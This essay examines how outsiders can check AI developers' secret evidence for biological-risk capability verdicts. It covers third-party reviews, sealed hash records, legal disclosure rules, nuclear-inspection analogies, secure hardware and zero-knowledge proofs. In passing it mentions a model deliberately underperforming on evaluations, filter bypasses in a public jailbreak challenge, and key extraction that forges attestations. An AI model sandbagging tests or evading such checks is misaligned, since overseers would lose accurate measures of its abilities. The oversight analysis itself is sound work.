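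METR learned from correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in its original review, then wrote a second version that assumes Anthropic will correct the sentence.

METR concluded that the risk was very low, but that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately establish this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because its own tests showed that the model fell short, and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a field of science. A reviewer of a biological verdict would have less outside evidence of this kind, since safeguards block many of the relevant uses and misuse tends to stay hidden.

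METR did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. It wrote that it lacked the expertise to look deeply into such fields. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator of automation in other sciences. METR thought this was likely right but wanted Anthropic to support it with evidence. METR's review therefore provides no support, even indirect, for any biological verdict.

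The terms of access also affect how far a review can be trusted. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR wants to limit such rights to redaction in future. The veto is less worrying than it might be because Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared.

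Speed is a harder problem. METR received the supplement on 6 March and finished its review 52 days later, on 27 April. By then Anthropic had released Mythos Preview, which the review doesn't cover. SecureBio spent only 18 days on GPT-6.2 Astra, the November successor to GPT-6 Astra. A review as deep as METR's would have to start much earlier to inform a verdict published on launch day.

For biology, the nearest equivalent is a report that SecureBio wrote on one of Anthropic's recent Risk Reports. The outside researchers who criticised the thin evidence on Mythos 5.1 wanted similar assessments for every major release, in which an assessor would see all the non-public data behind the verdict, ask follow-up questions and publish its conclusions.

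Some of SecureBio's rules for its own model assessments would suit a review of secret evidence. A developer may ask SecureBio to redact confidential business information but cannot remove results because they are unfavourable. SecureBio itself decides what hazardous material to withhold, after checking the material against a set of questions that models should refuse or consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. It then states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

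Some developers pay SecureBio to cover its costs. Payment never depends on a particular result, and SecureBio discloses whether it was paid. It also aims to publish its own report alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

A developer that decides whether to be reviewed, and by whom, can avoid a difficult review. Anthropic reduced this problem in April 2026 by authorising its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent governance body, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. According to The Next Web, the Trust had not requested a review by the time of the August report.

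For that report, Anthropic tried a reviewer that could read far more than any outsider, an instance of Mythos 5 with access to internal messages, documents and code. Anthropic told it to look for anything the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too heavily. The review took 24 minutes. The model wrote that the section under review was largely faithful but "more reassuring than the full record supports". It criticized Anthropic for fully redacting an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when a more abstract account would have been safe to print.

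Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but released the report without addressing them at length. A company's own model can't reassure outsiders who doubt the company, since the company trained it and decided what it could read. The model's objections still help a human reviewer, who now knows which redacted incident to ask about.

### Sealing the record

Reviewers can only judge the evidence that exists when they arrive. If someone disputes a verdict three years later, an investigator will want to know that the evidence hasn't changed since the day of the verdict. The developer can make this checkable with a sealed record, keeping the evidence secret but publishing a code at the time of the verdict that would no longer match if the evidence were altered.

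The code comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the file.

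For a capability verdict, the procedure could go like this:

1. Before testing, the developer writes a file with the test questions and answers, the thresholds, the rule for combining the results, the wording of the capability level and a hash of the model itself.
2. It adds a long random string to the file, computes the hash and publishes it with a date.
3. It runs the tests and puts the scores, transcripts and experts' notes in another file, again with a random string.
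4. It publishes the hash of that file in the system card, next to the verdict.
5. Later, an agreed party such as a government institute or a court receives both files, computes the hashes again and compares them with the published ones.

The random string stops people from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only a score between 0 and 100 with one decimal place, there would be 1,001 possible files, and anyone could hash them all in less than a second and see which one matched. Adding 256 random bits creates about 10⁷⁷ possibilities for each score.

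If the hashes match, the files have not changed since publication. To cheat, the developer would have to prepare two different files with the same hash, which takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts by the best known general method. At 10²¹ attempts a second, roughly the speed of the whole Bitcoin network, that would take about 11 billion years.

The developer can also hash each question separately and then combine the hashes in pairs until one is left, a structure called a Merkle tree. It can then reveal one question and prove that it belonged to the original set while keeping the others secret. For the 156 questions of OpenAI's test on unpublished protocols, each proof would need only eight extra hashes. An inspector could pick ten questions at random on the day of the inspection. If the marking key had wrong answers for 31 of the 156 questions, the inspector would have about a 90% chance of picking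 at least one of them.

A published hash of the decision rule would settle some of the doubts about OpenAI's High verdict on GPT-6 Astra, since three scores out of four give a yes under one rule and a no under a stricter one. A hash dated before the first run would also help with the Critical tests that OpenAI replaced for Astra, because OpenAI could later prove to an inspector that it chose the new tests without knowing Astra's scores.

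A hash can show that a file hasn't changed, but not that the test questions were good, that the testers tried hard to bring out the model's abilities, or that the file is complete. Anthropic's February risk assessment did not consider the platforms where its filters were off, and a sealed copy opened years later would have the same omission.

A dishonest developer could cheat in two simpler ways. It could seal one file with the lenient rule and another with the strict rule, publish both hashes in obscure places, and later open whichever file suited it. The defence is to publish a single hash for each file in the system card, where everyone can see that there is only one. The developer could also claim to have lost the file. Depositing an encrypted copy with someone else when the verdict comes out would prevent that, but it would also give thieves another place to steal the file from.

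The threat of opening the files also has to be real. If a developer misreports five verdicts and inspectors open the files for one verdict in ten at random, the developer has a 59% chance of getting away with all five. If inspectors check one in three, the chance falls to 13%.

Anthropic already keeps a secret and a public version of some documents, without a hash linking the two. In May 2025 it published a redacted version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, which argues that the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 met Anthropic's own standard. According to a note at the front, the internal version has more detail on proprietary information, information that could help threat actors, and "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement".

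The public version is still fairly informative. In a public challenge, for example, 339 people got past an earlier version of the filters on the first of eight questions, but only four of them did so on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours of effort. Anthropic cautions that it later deployed different filters.

A hash would have helped most with the "preliminary analyses". Staff may have refined them since, for good reasons, and an outsider who asked in 2028 what Anthropic knew in May 2025 would depend on Anthropic to find the right draft. A court could probably reconstruct much of that record from backups and emails, but an ordinary reviewer couldn't. Including the hash of the internal version in the opening note would have made the question easy to answer. Reviewers could do something similar by publishing hashes of the files they read.

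### Records and audits required by law

Three laws or codes bear on withheld evidence, and they reach the biological verdict to different degrees.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon.

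A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A redaction without a description gives readers little information. For example, the table of contents of Anthropic's February Risk Report lists one item only as "[Appendix redacted]". However, Anthropic wrote that report mainly for its own policy. A footnote explains that Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense and deals with the definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks.

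California law requires the developer to keep its records for five years, but doesn't require it to seal them by publishing something that would reveal a later change. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the state can punish a developer for giving a verdict it knew was wrong. But statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt, and a narrow "no" after an expert exercise would almost always qualify. Nobody in the state government has to check whether a sincere verdict is correct.

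The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the binding AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. Every signatory must assess four categories of risk, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A signatory defines risk tiers in terms of capabilities and sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the signatory describes its evaluations and their results and justifies why the remaining risk is acceptable, including the safety margins it has allowed.

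The AI Office receives this report without redactions unless national security law requires them, while the public may get only a summary. So the Code does cover the biological verdict, and an AI Office official may know the margin that readers of the system card have to guess. But the Code doesn't oblige the AI Office to confirm the verdict or to announce that it disagrees. If an official concluded that a "no" should have been a "yes", the public might see only that the developer had changed its safeguards.

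In Illinois, SB 315 requires audits from 2028. Whether an audit tests a verdict depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor checking only whether a developer followed its own framework could confirm that Anthropic ran the exercises it promised, applied the current wording of CB-2 and kept its records, without asking whether three chemists were enough. Checking whether the conclusion was right requires biologists and access to the transcripts. The first kind of audit would probably still have found the missing survey answer that METR found, because that only requires counting the replies.

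### Nuclear inspectors and a single light

Arms control negotiators faced a similar problem in the 1990s. The United States and Russia were dismantling warheads and wanted to show the world that the plutonium in their storage containers came from weapons. Inspectors could confirm this by measuring the radiation from a container, but detailed measurements would also reveal how the weapon was built. The two countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on the problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative.

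An information barrier is a measuring system inside a sealed enclosure that compares its readings with agreed limits and shows only whether the item passes. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated such a system to Russian visitors in the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration. They put a classified weapon component, in its container, in front of the instrument, which checked six attributes, including whether the item contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons grade and whether its mass exceeded a set limit. The visitors saw a red or green light for each attribute.

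The host fears that such a machine will leak secrets, perhaps through a hidden transmitter or a stray signal in the power supply, while the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green for anything. The machine has to reassure both of them, so neither can simply bring its own sealed box.

Several practices helped. The two sides agreed on the attributes and limits beforehand. The designers used simple components that an expert could examine, and built the system to shut down if anyone opened the enclosure during a measurement. Before the secret item came in, the visitors could watch the instrument measure unclassified plutonium whose properties they knew and see its readings. If the lights were correct in that test, the visitors had some reason to believe them when the readings were hidden.

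Inspectors can also choose equipment at random. Suppose the host supplies ten identical machines. The inspectors pick one to use and take the other nine home to pull apart. The one they use stays with the host because it has been near a weapon. A host that rigs one machine escapes detection only if the inspectors pick that one, a 10% chance. If it rigs two or more, the inspectors will always take at least one rigged machine home.

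The green lights still don't prove that the container holds a weapon. A lump of the right plutonium in the right shape would pass too, just as a model might pass a proxy test without being able to help anyone make a weapon. The Trilateral Initiative ended before any of its methods entered routine use, so nobody knows how well this trust would have lasted through years of real inspections.

In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a way to verify warheads without measuring anything secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that a warhead is identical to a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

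The inspectors shine neutrons through the item onto a set of detectors. Normally the pattern of counts would show what is inside. But the host secretly preloads each detector with an agreed total minus the count it expects from the reference warhead. If the agreed total is 5,000 and 1,000 neutrons should reach a certain detector, the host preloads 4,000. With a genuine warhead, every detector then reads about 5,000, and the inspectors see a blank picture. If the host has swapped in a fake that lets 1,500 neutrons through at that point, the detector reads 5,500. Random variation at that level is only about 70 counts, so the difference stands out.

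The preloads vary at random just as neutron counts do, so even the noise in the total reveals nothing. The host could try to cheat by loading one set of detectors to match a fake. The inspectors guard against this by choosing at random which set goes with the reference and which with the item under test. A doctored set has a 50% chance of ending up on the reference, where it produces a visible error. After ten rounds, a cheating host has about one chance in a thousand of going undetected.

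The 2014 proposal relied on simulations, and some of the same researchers demonstrated the principle in a laboratory two years later with simple metal cubes. The method depends on the reference being genuine, because if the host passes off a fake as the reference, every identical fake will match it.

Chemical weapons inspectors already use a simpler version of the same idea. Analysing samples at a factory could reveal the company's trade secrets, so the inspectors' software can run in a blinded mode that compares each sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention and reports only the matches. The company has to trust the software to hide the rest, and the inspectors have to trust the library. The main limit is that the software can't report a match with a chemical that isn't in the library. Governments added one family of nerve agents to the Convention's lists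 only after the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England. This problem is worse for a biological capability level that covers novel threats, because nobody can list in advance what a model might help to invent.

### Evaluations inside secure hardware

AI evaluation has the same conflict between host and inspector. A developer doesn't want outsiders to copy its model, and an evaluator doesn't want the developer to see its private questions. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, where a program can run without the computer's owner being able to read its data. The processor can also sign a statement containing the hash of the program it is running, which is called attestation.

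Schnabl, Hugenroth, Marino and colleagues (2025) used processor attestation in *Attestable Audits* to design evaluations for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. Both sides first inspect the evaluation program and agree on its hash. The developer then encrypts its model and the auditor encrypts its questions, and each releases its key only once the processor has attested that it is running the agreed program. The program tests the model and outputs a signed result with the hashes of the model, the questions and the code. The prototype ran common benchmarks on Meta's openly available Llama 3.1.

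In biology the output could be a single word, such as "above" if the model scores over the indicative threshold. The evaluator's questions would stay secret even from the developer, which would remove one worry about training on the test. The parties would have to limit the number of runs, because a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal much more than a single answer.

Users of the method have to trust the processor's manufacturer and, to some extent, whoever has physical control of the processor. In October 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from the protected areas of current server processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000 and was connected between the processor and its memory. Someone with those keys could forge an attestation. The attack requires access to the machine, which a developer testing a model in its own data centre would have. Putting the machine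 in a neutral place, as arms inspectors might, would make the attack harder, but the developer would then have to send an encrypted copy of its most valuable model off-site.

The method also doesn't correct a poorly designed test. If the agreed program uses weak prompts, or the model deliberately underperforms, the processor will sign a score that is too low. The program would also have to specify how to treat refusals. Whether GPT-6 Astra crossed the tacit-knowledge threshold depended on that choice, and either result would have had a valid signature.

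### Proving a score

A developer can avoid relying on a chip by giving a mathematical proof of the score. South, Camuto, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs*, did this with a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. The developer publishes a hash of the model's parameters, runs the model on a public set of questions and produces a proof that a model with that hash gives those results. Anyone can check the proof without learning the parameters. If the developer later serves customers a different model, it can't produce proofs for that model that match the published hash.

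The questions were public in that design. A developer could hide them from the public by publishing only their hash and proving the score on the hidden set. But the developer would need to know the questions, because it has to run the model on them to construct the proof. An outside evaluator with private questions would have to reveal them to the developer, whereas secure hardware can keep them hidden from it. This isn't a problem for tests the developer writes itself, as OpenAI does. The proof would then show that the score is correct for those questions, but an inspector would still have to read some of them to judge their quality.

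Developers don't already do this mainly because constructing a proof takes far more computing than running the model. South and colleagues worked with models much smaller than a flagship, but progress since then has been quick. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, produced a proof for a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, proving one answer to each of the 156 questions in OpenAI's test on unpublished protocols would take about 39 hours. With 32 attempts per question, the number OpenAI used on its tacit-knowledge test, it would take 52 days, though many machines could share the work. Flagship models are presumably much larger and write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so proving their answers today would take many times more computing.

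Proof systems also usually round a model's arithmetic slightly. The rounding hardly matters for a model 30 points above a threshold, but it could change the verdict for one that is half a point above.

Both techniques need a test that a program can run and score. OpenAI's counts for High and Critical mostly come from such tests, so a developer could in principle attach a signed or proven result to each score. Anthropic's "no" verdicts at CB-2 rest largely on expert judgement, and a proof can't show that the judgement is sound. To check it, an outsider needs someone with the right training to read the transcripts, preferably with a published hash to show that they are the originals.
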